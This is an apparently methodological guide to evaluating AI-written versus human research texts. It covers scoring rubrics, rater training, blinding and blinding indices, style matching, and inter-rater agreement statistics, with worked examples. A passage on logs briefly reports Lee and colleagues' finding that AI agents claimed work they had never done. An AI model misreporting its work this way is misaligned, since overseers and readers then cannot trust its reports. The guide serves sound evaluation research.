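| Strength | Leaves the attacked claims untouched | Substantially weakens them | Refutes them completely |
| Correctness | Every statement is wrong | Half the statements are wrong | No statement is wrong |
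| Clarity | Almost impossible to tell what it means | Vague, but with a visible direction | Precise enough to pin down |
| Dead weight | No useless content | About half is useless | All of it is useless |

They also scored whether the critique kept to a single issue, and how good it was overall.

Some of these numbers can be interpreted using probability. Suppose that, according to a position, X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and either one would establish Z. The chance of Z is then 75%. Without X it drops to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. Similarly, a strength of 0.5 means that a reader who fully believed the attacked claims should now believe them half as much.

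The correctness scale comes closest to measuring factual accuracy, but raters had to verify empirical claims only when this was easy. Otherwise, they could use their own estimate of how likely a claim was to be true. If a critique had cited the false 0.3-point gain from the school report, a rater without access to the study could have followed the rules and scored the claim as probably true.

Errors also don't necessarily lower the strength score. A critique that is 90% wrong but contains one devastating argument should generally damage the position as much as that argument would alone. The errors lower its score for correctness and, to some extent, for overall quality.

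Raters often couldn't tell whether a critique made a strong case against a minor claim or a weak case against a major one. One critique in the dataset argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces voters to think strategically. One rater gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. But they agreed about how much the critique hurt the position, since strength times centrality is 0.34 for the first rater and 0.32 for the second, and both gave the critique 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters only on the product, though they keep both scales because the distinction helps raters think and understand each other's scores.

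When scores differed widely, the raters discussed them. Anyone who had overlooked something could add a new rating with an explanation, and the original stayed on record. To test the effect of discussion, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's scores, and two more rated some of them. They then met for seven to eight hours, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. On the critiques that all six rated, each rater's initial scores differed from the final average by 0.064 to 0.149 on average. After discussion, the difference was 0.044 to 0.065. Some of this narrowing is automatic because the final average is calculated from the final scores.

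Many of the large gaps between ratings arose because raters had read the critique differently or had misjudged by eye what share of its statements was correct. Three large disagreements remained after all the discussion. One was over a critique arguing that lacking money or ability makes a person less free, which compares someone born without legs to someone whose legs the government removed at birth. One rater gave it 0.34 for correctness, while three others gave it between 0.90 and 0.95. Rewording the scale would not have resolved this disagreement, because the critique rests on an intuition that only some people share.

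### The Aunt Dahlia example

Many philosophers hold that a conclusion about what ought to be the case can't follow from premises that only describe what is the case. One position in the dataset is that the following argument is a counterexample. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and both premises look like plain descriptions.

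One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another puts the "ought" in the second premise. Three people rated both critiques, and Cooper and colleagues also show how Claude Opus 4, an AI system from 2025, rated the critique of the first premise:

| Scale | Critique of the first premise, three raters | Critique of the first premise, Claude Opus 4 | Critique of the second premise, three raters |
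|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The critique of the first premise is wrong because the premise only reports a belief. "Tom believes in ghosts" can be true in a world without ghosts, and "Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry" can be true in a world without moral obligations. But the second premise, that all of her beliefs are true, implies a moral claim, because it means people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do.

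The mistaken critique is short and relevant, and it deserves its full marks for clarity because anyone can understand it at once. In its explanation, Claude Opus 4 correctly identified the premise as describing a belief, but then treated the "ought" inside that belief as part of the premise's own claim. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that worked examples in the prompt prevented some of these mistakes.

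One human rater's scores also break a rule in the rubric. Under the rubric, a critique with zero correctness must also get zero for strength, but the rater gave the mistaken critique 0 for correctness and 0.10 for strength. The rater may have used an earlier version of the rubric, or may have forgotten this rule among several pages of others.

### Two sample scales

The following scales for validity and sophistication are untested illustrations. To score validity, the rater assumes that the factual premises are true and judges whether each step from them is sound. To score sophistication, the rater considers only the objections and doubts that the question raises.

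| Score | Validity | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The premises strongly support the conclusion, and the text explains every step that a careful sceptic would question. | The text answers the most serious objections and rival explanations, identifies what is uncertain and why, and adjusts its conclusion to match. |
| 4 | The support is strong, but a minor step is missing or the conclusion goes slightly too far. | The text does most of this, but leaves a gap that probably wouldn't change the conclusion. |
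| 3 | The premises support only a weaker conclusion, or an important step is missing. | The text answers some relevant objections fairly, but omits one that could change the conclusion. |
| 2 | The premises support only a small part of the conclusion. | The text answers only weak objections, or hedges without naming a specific doubt. |
| 1 | The premises are irrelevant to the conclusion or point the other way. | The text ignores objections and uncertainty, or dismisses them without reasons. |

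The school report gets a 4 for validity, even though its figure of 0.3 grade points is false. If the figure were true, it would be a good reason to reschedule the buses. The report doesn't explain why the board's own students would gain as much as those in the study, but that missing step is minor if the schools are alike.

With the correct figure of 0.03, the report gets a 2, because students would still sleep longer but the gain in grades would be too small to justify the cost. The instruction above the table matters here because the report also states that the gain is worth the cost, and a rater who had to accept that statement as a premise would still give the corrected report a 4.

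Sophistication is harder to score. The report's answers to its two objections are good, but it doesn't cover whether schools with later starts differ from other schools in ways that affect grades. A rater who thinks such differences are unlikely to matter gives a 4, and one who thinks they might explain the whole effect gives a 3. The scale narrows the disagreement to one question, but the raters need some knowledge of education research to answer it.

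### Training, practice and "cannot judge"

Good anchors don't help if raters don't learn them. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or not watch an 11-minute training video about the NIH scale. The professors then tried to match four short descriptions, copied from the NIH's definitions, to the correct scores. The untrained group matched 35% correctly and the trained group 74%. Reviewing experience made no difference, though the experienced reviewers had served on an average of 19 panels.

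The untrained professors rated the weaker proposals too highly. Sattler and colleagues suggest that academic grading may cause errors like this, because 50% is a failing grade in a course but the middle of the NIH scale means "good". The video warned about this difference and included practice proposals with correct answers. Agreement also improved, from an intraclass correlation of 0.61 to 0.89, though four descriptions are too few to estimate agreement precisely.

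This was an easy test, because nobody had to read a real proposal and decide how serious its weaknesses were. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, a trial with actual grant reviewers, those who received individual feedback on their scoring agreed no better than those who received a general report. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which training helped reviewers find more errors in manuscripts, but the improvement did not last.

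Practice items work best when raters score them independently, discuss the differences and then leave them out of the results. The raters of the weight-loss videos did this with ten pilot videos. For AI-written research, the two versions of the school report would make a useful practice pair. A rater who lowers the original version's validity score after learning that 0.3 is false has misunderstood the scale, and practice can reveal this before the study starts.

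Raters also need a way to say that they can't judge something. Otherwise they have to give a number even when they're guessing, and Sattler and colleagues note that some reviewers hesitate to give a low score when part of a proposal is unfamiliar to them. A generous guess then looks the same as an informed opinion. Similarly, in the rubric of Cooper and colleagues, a critique too unclear for the rater to tell whether any of it is right gets 0.5 for correctness, the same score as a critique in which half the statements are wrong. But the unclear critique also gets a low clarity score, and Cooper and colleagues ignore the correctness score when clarity is below 0.5.

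A separate "cannot judge" box prevents the confusion, but raters may use it to avoid hard decisions, so researchers should report how often raters ticked it and for which texts. Another option is to ask for an interval, as The Unjournal does, so that an evaluator who knows little can give a very wide one.

### What the numbers mean

Scores on a five-point scale are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Averages treat the steps as equal. Suppose one report gets two 4s and another gets a 3 and a 5, so both average 4. If the step from 4 to 5 is twice as large as the step from 3 to 4, the second report is better on average. If it is half as large, the first is better.

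The steps on a rating scale can be unequal in practice. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* describes a scale from 1 ("excellent") to 4 ("deficient"). The difference between "excellent" and "good" could decide whether a project deserved funding, but the difference between "fair" and "deficient" hardly mattered, because neither project would be funded. Percentiles are evenly spaced in rank, but not necessarily in quality. Papers at the 50th and 60th percentiles may be almost equally good, while a paper at the 99th may be much better than one at the 89th.

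Even on a fine scale, equal numerical steps may not represent equal differences in judgment. Cooper and colleagues define strength as a proportion, which should make the steps equal, but when raters discussed differences of less than 0.3 in the middle of the scale, they occasionally found no concrete reason for them. Near the ends, even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually reflected a real disagreement. It is safer to publish the full distribution of scores with the average, and to check whether the main result holds when only the order of the scores is used.

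### Scoring singly or comparing pairs

A rater who compares two reports side by side doesn't need to know what a score of 3 means. A harsh rater is equally harsh on both reports, so harshness doesn't affect which one wins. This is a large advantage when each rater sees only a few texts.

A comparison, however, doesn't show whether either report is any good. Comparing two papers that failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check would still produce a winner. There are also many more comparisons than reports. Each rater needs to give only 30 scores to rate 30 reports, but those reports form 435 pairs. Comparisons also work only between texts on the same question, so when Cooper and colleagues measure how well AI judges rank critiques, they can't use the 163 positions that have only one rated critique. They keep a second measure based on absolute scores, partly because someone who wants a very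 strong critique needs a score of 0.9 to mean roughly 0.9.

Wang and Shah prove that scores can convey more than the order in which each rater ranks papers, even if raters use the scale in arbitrary ways. Many researchers had assumed the opposite. Suppose two papers have true qualities of 0.8 and 0.4, and a coin toss decides which of two reviewers reads which paper. The strict reviewer scores a paper at two fifths of its true quality, and the lenient reviewer adds 0.6 to that. If the lenient reviewer reads the better paper, it gets 0.92 and the other gets 0.16, so the order is right. If the strict reviewer reads the better paper, it gets 0.32 and the other gets 0.76, so the order is wrong. Always trusting the higher score is therefore correct half the time, no better than guessing.

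But the gap between the scores is 0.76 when the order is right and only 0.44 when it is wrong. Let d be the gap, and trust the higher score with probability

½ × (1 + d / (1 + d)).

This picks the better paper 72% of the time in the first case and 35% of the time in the second, or about 53% overall. The gain over chance is small, but a method that uses only each reviewer's ranking would do no better than chance here, since each reviewer read one paper. Wang and Shah show that some gain remains no matter how oddly reviewers use the scale, as long as each gives better papers higher scores.

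Some evidence suggests that comparisons can identify influential work. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a study in which AI agents that compared manuscripts in pairs identified highly cited papers better than conventional ratings did. However, citations measure attention, and false results can also be highly cited.

Researchers with enough time can score every text and then compare those that tie with each other. Ties may be common. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), where people evaluated reviews from a machine-learning conference, 29% of pairs of evaluations had the same overall score, and 37% to 40% had the same score on any given criterion.

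## What blinding removes and what it leaves

Even with a clear scale, raters may score the author instead of the text. In *The impact of text topic and assumed human vs. AI authorship* (2024), readers rated supposedly human authors 0.95 standard deviations higher in competence than ChatGPT. Researchers use blinding to keep opinions like this out of the scores.

### What to hide

A rater who sees an author's name may score the author's reputation. Names also appear in references, because researchers cite their own work. For *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology* (2023), the researchers deleted all references that named one of the study's authors or reviewers. Metadata, such as a file's name or the program that created it, can also reveal the source, so the raters for *Borrowed or kept?* (2026) got shuffled essays without metadata or AI markers.

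Formatting can reveal an AI author and sway a rater who likes tidy headings. *The detectability paradox* (2026) removed formatting from a set of reports before medical experts guessed who had written them. A shared template may also help hide the source. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (2023), eight experts identified the source of every abstract without subheadings, but only 84% of those with four standard subheadings.

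Raters may reward length for its own sake, and length can also hint at whether a human or an AI wrote the text. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had eight urologists read 60 abstracts of 15 published studies, with each study represented by its original human abstract and three new ones by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers gave all the abstracts the same four headings but did not standardize their lengths. The human abstracts ran from 135 to 572 words and the AI abstracts from 241 to 377, so a very short or very long abstract probably had a human author.

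Stock phrases are harder to remove because they are part of the text. All the ChatGPT essays in *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (2023) began their last section with "In conclusion". A rater who notices this pattern can recognize the other ChatGPT essays, and may then score them as machine writing.

Presentation order also matters. If all the AI texts come in one block, a rater who recognises one can infer the others. Order can also change scores when raters don't guess which texts are AI-written. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), readers studied one abstract closely, then saw two other versions of it and chose their favourite of the three. They picked the version they had studied 22% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, perhaps because they had spent longer finding faults in it. Giving each rater a different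 random order spreads such effects across the texts. Hack and colleagues used one random order for all eight urologists, so they couldn't separate the effect of an abstract's position from the effect of the abstract itself.

### Whether raters can still guess

A study is formally blinded if nobody tells the raters who wrote what, but the blinding succeeds only if they can't work it out. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for judging studies of medical chatbots, advises researchers to test whether the blinding worked, for example by asking raters to identify the AI answers, because AI text can have a recognisable style.

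Raters' success at recognising AI writing varies a lot. Cooper and colleagues remark that AI authorship was often obvious in their critiques, and *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (2025) concludes that experts can recognise ChatGPT's writing. But in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (2025), readers of Japanese texts correctly identified only 31.5% of the human ones, though a statistical analysis of style could tell the sources apart. A text can therefore contain clues to its source that human raters miss but software might detect.

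Clinical researchers have the same problem when patients guess whether they got the real treatment. One common measure is Bang's blinding index, which researchers calculate separately for each group. For texts, the groups are AI-written and human-written. If every rater guesses and p is the share of correct guesses for one group, the index is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones:

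B = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The blinding index is 1 if every guess is right, 0 if half are right and −1 if every guess is wrong. If raters may answer "don't know", the index is the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of answers. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* treated values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing and values of 0.2 or more as a sign of unblinding.

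*The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* (DeTemple, Störzer and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 short reviews of keyhole versus robotic liver surgery, one from each of ten AI writing tools and four surgeons in training, all given the same prompt. Three experienced liver surgeons scored the texts, which had random numbers instead of names, and judged whether a human or an AI had written each one. They recognised AI text in 22 of 30 judgments (73%) and human text in 11 of 12 (92%). The index is 2 × 22/30 − 1, or 0.47, for the AI texts and 0.83 for the human ones, so the formal blinding mostly failed.

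Some of the clues were probably real faults in the AI texts. Two AI tools gave no references even though the prompt asked for them, and only 46% of the references in the AI texts were listed in PubMed, the main medical database, compared with 100% in the human texts. The researchers couldn't have hidden this clue without improving the AI texts, so a high index doesn't always mean that they were careless about blinding.

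The study is also a poor guide to current AI, because the researchers generated the texts before Google released its Bard chatbot, about three years before the paper appeared. Even then, all three surgeons mistook GPT-4's review for a human's.

Bang's index can mislead when most people lean towards the same guess. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) discusses an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients given real acupuncture and 36 of 45 given sham acupuncture guessed that theirs was real. Patients in both groups tended to believe that their treatment was real, and this produced an index of 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, which looks like a serious failure of blinding.

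Petroff and colleagues propose comparing the groups directly. For texts, this means the share of AI texts that raters call AI minus the share of human texts that they call AI. In the acupuncture trial, the same calculation gives 75% − 80%, or −0.05, so the blinding worked. When everybody guesses, this difference equals the average of the two Bang indices, so a lean towards one answer cancels out.

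Markers in a study at Durham University tended to guess that a human had written the work they were marking. Yeadon, Agra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI and human authorship quality in academic writing through physics essays*, collected 30 student submissions from before ChatGPT's release and generated 30 with GPT-4. Each submission contained five essays of about 285 words. Five markers gave each submission a mark out of 100, then guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. The average of the five guesses was right for 24 of the 30 human submissions but only 15 of the 30 AI ones.

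| Study | AI texts identified | Human texts identified | Bang's index, AI | Bang's index, human | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTemple and colleagues | 73% | 92% | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Yeadon and colleagues (averaged guesses) | 50% | 80% | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Hack and colleagues | 49% | 62% | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The newest AI systems were the hardest to recognise, but the studies also used different kinds of text, so differences between the systems may not explain the whole trend. The urologists' confidence didn't predict whether they were right, and they agreed with each other about which abstracts were AI-written no more than expected by chance.

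An average can also hide differences between AI systems. The urologists recognised 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts but 40% of Claude's, which gives indices of 0.14 and −0.20. If raters dislike AI writing, GPT-5.5 would lose more points than Claude for work of the same quality. GPT-5.5 got the lowest average quality score, 3.21 out of 5 compared with 3.48 for Claude. But its abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as the others, which may have made them easier to recognise and less pleasant to read.

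Researchers also have to decide when to ask for guesses. Petroff and colleagues recommend asking patients before the treatment has had time to work, because a patient who feels better may guess correctly for that reason alone. Rating studies have no equivalent moment, because asking before the scoring encourages raters to look for signs of AI, while asking afterwards lets their view of a text's quality influence the guess. Asking afterwards seems better, because the question can't then change the scores. Petroff and colleagues would also drop the "don't know" option, since its use depends heavily on how staff put the question. In one trial, 29% of patients chose it at one site and 72% at another.

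### Whether the guesses change the scores

Failed blinding only biases the scores if raters treat a text differently once they suspect an AI wrote it. The liver surgeons used a scale from 1 (very good) to 5 (very poor). Texts at least one of them took for human averaged 1.96, and texts they recognised as AI averaged 2.80. But the first group includes all four human reviews, which may have been better. The surgeons also recorded their guesses on the same sheet as their scores, so either could have influenced the other.

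The Durham markers gave human submissions an average of 66.9 and AI submissions 65.7, a difference small enough to be chance. Across all the marks, though, stronger suspicion of AI correlated with lower marks (−0.40). Differences between markers may explain part of this, because a generous marker who rarely suspects AI would produce the same pattern. The five markers' own correlations ranged from −0.68 to 0.13 and averaged only −0.25. The markers guessed whether AI was used after marking, so they may also have suspected AI because an essay was weak. But they also reacted to some features unrelated to quality, such as em dashes, and to essays laid out as numbered lists.

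In a 2024 essay contest at the journal *Stroke*, 38 members of the editorial board reviewed 34 essays on controversial topics in stroke care, 22 written by people and 12 by AI. Silva, Khera and colleagues report in *Reviewer Experience Detecting and Judging Human Versus Artificial Intelligence Content* that the reviewers correctly identified the type of author only 50% of the time. The reviewers rated the AI essays higher for composition and, according to the Yale Daily News article *Readers can’t accurately distinguish between AI and human essays, researchers find*, for structure. The more persuasive they found an essay, the more likely they were to think an AI had written it. Yet they were less likely to choose an essay as the best on its topic if they thought it was by AI.

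That combination is hard to explain by quality alone, which suggests that some reviewers penalised essays they suspected were written by AI. The contest and the Durham study both used AI systems from before 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well AI writes now, but a bias against suspected AI text could easily persist with newer systems.

Researchers can better test how knowing the source affects ratings by giving raters the same texts and choosing at random which raters learn the source. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), physicians instead rated AI answers while knowing their source, then rated answers to other questions without knowing it. Any change in their scores could come from the new questions rather than the blinding.

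In a randomised study by Akpinar and colleagues, 69 readers with a background in machine learning or related subjects rated abstracts written by people, written by AI, or written by people and then edited by AI. Some readers learned the true source of each abstract, and the rest had to guess. They guessed correctly 35 times out of 98, about the one in three expected by chance.

On a scale from −2 to 2, the readers' average trust was:

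| Source of the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Human | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Readers who had to guess who wrote the abstracts gave the fully AI-written ones the highest average rating, while readers who knew gave them the lowest. A bias against AI would produce this reversal, but the gaps are small for so few readers, and the study tested each average against a neutral score rather than against the other group's average. The study also used a small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B.

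Knowing the source never lowered average trust, even for AI abstracts, whereas earlier experiments mostly found that an AI label lowers ratings. Akpinar and colleagues cite one by Zhu and colleagues in which identical texts got far better ratings when labeled "Human" than when labeled "AI". Having to guess the source may have distracted readers, since those who guessed commented on tone and pronouns, while those who knew the source asked for numbers and evidence. If so, a rater who is trying to spot AI text may judge a text less well than one who knows its source. But the study had no group that was neither told the source nor asked to guess it, so the problem may be the guessing task rather than blinding.

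### Rewriting every text in one style

Style matching hides the source more thoroughly. An editor or an AI system rewrites all the texts, human and AI, in the same style, changing only the wording and layout. Liu and colleagues did a light version when they had ChatGPT correct typos and grammar in the human physics plans. Hack and colleagues chose to have the AI systems write new abstracts from the study's text instead of rewriting the published ones. They note that rewriting would have isolated style better but been less realistic.

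Rewriting can also change what a text claims. Suppose the beaver report says, "Flood peaks fell by 30% after beavers built dams." An editor might shorten this to "Beaver dams cut flood peaks by 30%." The new sentence claims that the dams caused the whole fall, but the report attributes only part of it to them. A rater who objects to this would be penalising the author for the editor's mistake. AI editors may be prone to such changes. Akpinar and colleagues mention work by Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that AI summaries of research tend to exaggerate and overgeneralise. Summarising changes a text more than rewriting does, but dropping a "probably" in a rewrite is the same kind of error.

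An editor can also repair an argument by accident. A competent rewrite of the shuffled beaver report, for example, would put its sentences back in order, and the structure score would then measure the editor's work. Adding a missing "because" could likewise raise the validity score. Style matching therefore suits studies of ideas or factual content much better than studies of how well a text argues.

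Researchers who have outputs rewritten before rating can ask a second person to compare the claims, numbers, qualifiers and references in each rewrite with the original. They can also have separate raters score some of the texts in both versions. If the scores differ a lot between versions, either the style affected the ratings or the rewrite changed the content, and the comparison of claims can help show which.

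### Fluency stays in the text

Even if blinding works so well that raters can guess the author no better than chance, it can remove only their opinion of the author and not the effect of fluency, since the text stays the same. The invented school report is just as easy to read without its author's name, and its false figure of 0.3 grade points looks just as plausible.

One of Akpinar and colleagues' readers thought an AI-written abstract was written by "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". The reader didn't know the source, so the label can't have created this impression. The reviewers of the stroke essays likewise preferred the composition of the AI essays, although they identified them no better than chance.

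Style matching reduces differences in fluency between texts, which makes a comparison fairer. It doesn't make raters better at finding errors, though, and it may make a badly written false report more convincing.

Credibility ratings do not establish accuracy either. The urologists gave all four sources similar credibility scores, from 3.28 to 3.42 out of 5, but they read only the abstracts. Their scores therefore show how believable the abstracts seemed, not whether the abstracts accurately described the studies.

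### When the source is useful evidence

One objection to blinding is that it removes information a careful reader would want. Suppose that 40% of AI reports on some topic contain a false decisive claim, compared with 10% of human reports. A blinded rater who knows that half the reports are AI-written can only assume a 25% risk for each one. Knowing the source would change that to 40% or 10%, and the rater could check the AI reports more carefully.

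Knowing a report's source can help raters judge its accuracy, as the objection says, but using it would bias a comparison of AI and human work. If raters score AI reports lower because such reports tend to be worse, the study will find them worse whatever they contain. An author's record also describes only past work. A person may have a record covering decades, while a new AI system has hardly any, and its predecessor's record may be out of date.

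Logs and data are more valuable because they concern the text itself. In Lee and colleagues' study, for example, they revealed claims of work that the AI agents had never done. But logs and data are hard to blind. Although researchers can remove names from a dataset, a log of an AI agent's commands will probably reveal that an AI did the work.

Researchers can avoid most of this conflict by working in two stages. Raters first score the argument without knowing its source, and the researchers lock those scores. The same raters or other people then see the source, logs and data, check the claims, and record their findings separately. The later evidence can't change the blinded scores, and the people checking the facts can use it. This method takes more time, and it doesn't help if the text reveals its author in the first stage.

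A reader who is only deciding whether to rely on one report has no reason to stay blinded. The school board isn't comparing authors, so it should look at everything available, starting with the study the report cites for its figure of 0.3 points.

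## How agreement between raters is measured

Blinded raters can still disagree. If one expert gives a report a 5 and another gives it a 2, at least one score depends more on the expert than on the report. Researchers therefore measure inter-rater reliability, which is how closely raters' scores or rankings of the same texts match. Several statistics measure this, and they can produce very different values from the same scores.

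The following invented scores are few enough to work through by hand. Three raters score the overall quality of four reports from 1 to 5:

| Report | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Raters A and B agree on every score. Rater C ranks the reports in the same order but scores each one a point lower. Whether C agrees with the others depends on whether agreement is measured by rank order or by exact score.

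### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same score. It is 100% for A and B and 0% for A and C. Across all three pairs of raters, 4 of the 12 comparisons (33%) match.

Raters can also match by luck. Two people who toss coins to call each report "good" or "bad" will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let Po be the share of cases in which the raters matched, and Pe the share in which they would match if each gave out their usual mix of scores at random. Then

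κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Kappa is 1 if the raters always match, 0 if they match as often as chance predicts, and negative if they match less often. A and C each use four different scores once, and they share three of them (4, 3 and 2). Their chance of matching is therefore 3 × ¼ × ¼, or 0.19. They never match, so kappa is (0 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or −0.23. This means they agree less often than chance predicts, although they rank the reports identically.

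Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters for every text. Fleiss' kappa, which *ReportLogic* used for its annotators, allows larger panels, and the raters can differ between texts as long as each text gets the same number of ratings.

The correction for chance can be large when one answer is common. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), annotators agreed on 88.5% of their labels for the stance of a claim, but kappa was only 0.623. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced roughly 70% agreement.

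### Large and small disagreements

Percent agreement and ordinary kappa treat a 5 and a 4 as no closer together than a 5 and a 1. Weighted kappa takes the distance between scores into account. If Do is the average disagreement between the raters and De is the average disagreement that chance predicts, then

weighted κ = 1 − Do / De.

A and C are always one point apart, so Do is 1. Pairing each of A's scores with each of C's gives an average gap of 1.5 points, so De is 1.5 and weighted kappa is 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33. Many researchers square the gaps so that large disagreements count for more. Do is still 1, but De rises to 3.5 and weighted kappa to 0.71. The same eight scores can give a kappa of −0.23, 0.33 or 0.71, so a reader can't interpret a kappa without knowing the weights.

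Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − Do/De, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It estimates chance disagreement from all the raters' scores pooled, not from each rater's scores separately. Researchers choose a measure of distance that suits the scale. For the three raters in the table, alpha is 0.21 if any two different scores count as complete disagreement, and 0.79 if the distance is the squared difference between scores.

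Kappa and alpha can be low even when raters agree on most texts, if nearly all the texts belong in one category. Suppose two raters look for serious gaps in the arguments of 100 reports. They both pass 88 reports and both flag 2, and each rater flags another 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the reports. But each rater passes 93 of them, so they would be expected to agree on 0.93² + 0.07², or 87%, by chance, and kappa is only 0.23.

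The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed coefficients that are less sensitive to this imbalance, AC1 for unordered categories and AC2 for ordered ones. With two categories, AC1 uses the formula for kappa but sets Pe to 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of reports that the raters flag. Here p is 0.07, so Pe is 0.13 and AC1 is 0.89.

Both numbers are correct. AC1 reflects the raters' agreement that most of the reports are fine. But they agreed on only two of the 12 reports that at least one of them flagged. The kappa of 0.23 is therefore more useful for judging whether the raters can find bad arguments, preferably alongside the counts.

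### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, has two common versions, which differ in whether a rater's harshness counts as disagreement. If V stands for the variance in scores from each source, and noise covers everything except the texts and the raters' harshness, the two versions are:

ICC for exact agreement = V(texts) / (V(texts) + V(raters) + V(noise))

ICC for ranking = V(texts) / (V(texts) + V(noise))

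In the table, the reports' average scores are 4.67, 3.67, 2.67 and 1.67, which have a variance of 1.67. The raters' averages are 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5, which have a variance of 0.33. There is no noise, because rater C scores every report exactly one point lower than the other two raters do. The ICC for ranking is therefore 1.67 / 1.67, or 1.00, and the ICC for exact agreement is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.33), or 0.83. With real scores, a researcher would also have to subtract the part of these variances that comes from noise.

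"Ranking" is a slightly loose name, because to get a 1.00 raters must also agree on the differences in score between texts. Statistics textbooks call this version "consistency", a term that describes the raters' scores, not whether a text contradicts itself.

The ranking version is suitable when every rater scores every text and only the order matters, because C's harshness lowers the scores of all four reports equally. The exact version is better if different people score different texts or if a score has to pass a threshold. For example, if a journal accepts anything rated 3 or higher, Report 3 passes with A's score but fails with C's.

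An ICC also depends on how much the texts vary in quality. Suppose the variance from noise is 1. If the variance in quality is 4, the ICC for ranking is 4/5, or 0.8. If the variance in quality is only 1, the ICC falls to 0.5, even though the raters are just as careful. A low ICC for reports from several similar AI systems may therefore mean only that the reports are about equally good.

Percent agreement has the opposite problem. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), an automated judge gave 59 of 60 texts the top score for coherence. Two judges that scored this way would agree on almost every text, but their scores would rarely help anyone choose between texts.

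### Choosing a statistic

The choice of agreement statistic depends on the rating scale and on which raters scored which outputs. The table below adapts a rule for evaluations of AI agents from *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) and adds Gwet's coefficients.

| Scale | Raters | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories | The same two for every text | Cohen's kappa |
| Unordered categories | Three or more, with the same number per text | Fleiss' kappa |
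| Ordered points, such as 1 to 5 | The same two for every text | Weighted kappa, or alpha with a distance for ordered scores |
| Ordered points, such as 1 to 5 | Three or more | Alpha with a distance for ordered scores |
| Fine numerical scale, such as 0 to 100 | The same raters for every text | ICC, for ranking or exact agreement depending on the use |
| Any | Some ratings missing, or a varying number per text | Alpha with a distance that fits the scale |
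| Categories, one of them very common | Any | One of the above, with Gwet's coefficient and the raw counts beside it |

Many studies use the ICC for scores from 1 to 5 as well, which assumes that the steps between points are equal.

Researchers often describe a kappa above 0.61 as "substantial", following a scale that Landis and Koch made for behavioural science. Caban argues that this scale has no special authority for evaluating AI, and proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for decisions about deployment or legal compliance. These cut-offs are also partly conventions, but requiring more agreement makes sense when more depends on the score. Many studies don't report enough to apply any cut-off. Of 55 evaluation papers Caban surveyed, 26 gave no statistic that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers to cover particular kinds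 of failure, so the share may differ in the field as a whole.

### One rater or several

Averaging several raters' scores cancels part of the noise. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 0.75. Reliability rises to 0.80 with four raters and 0.91 with ten, so each extra rater adds less than the last.

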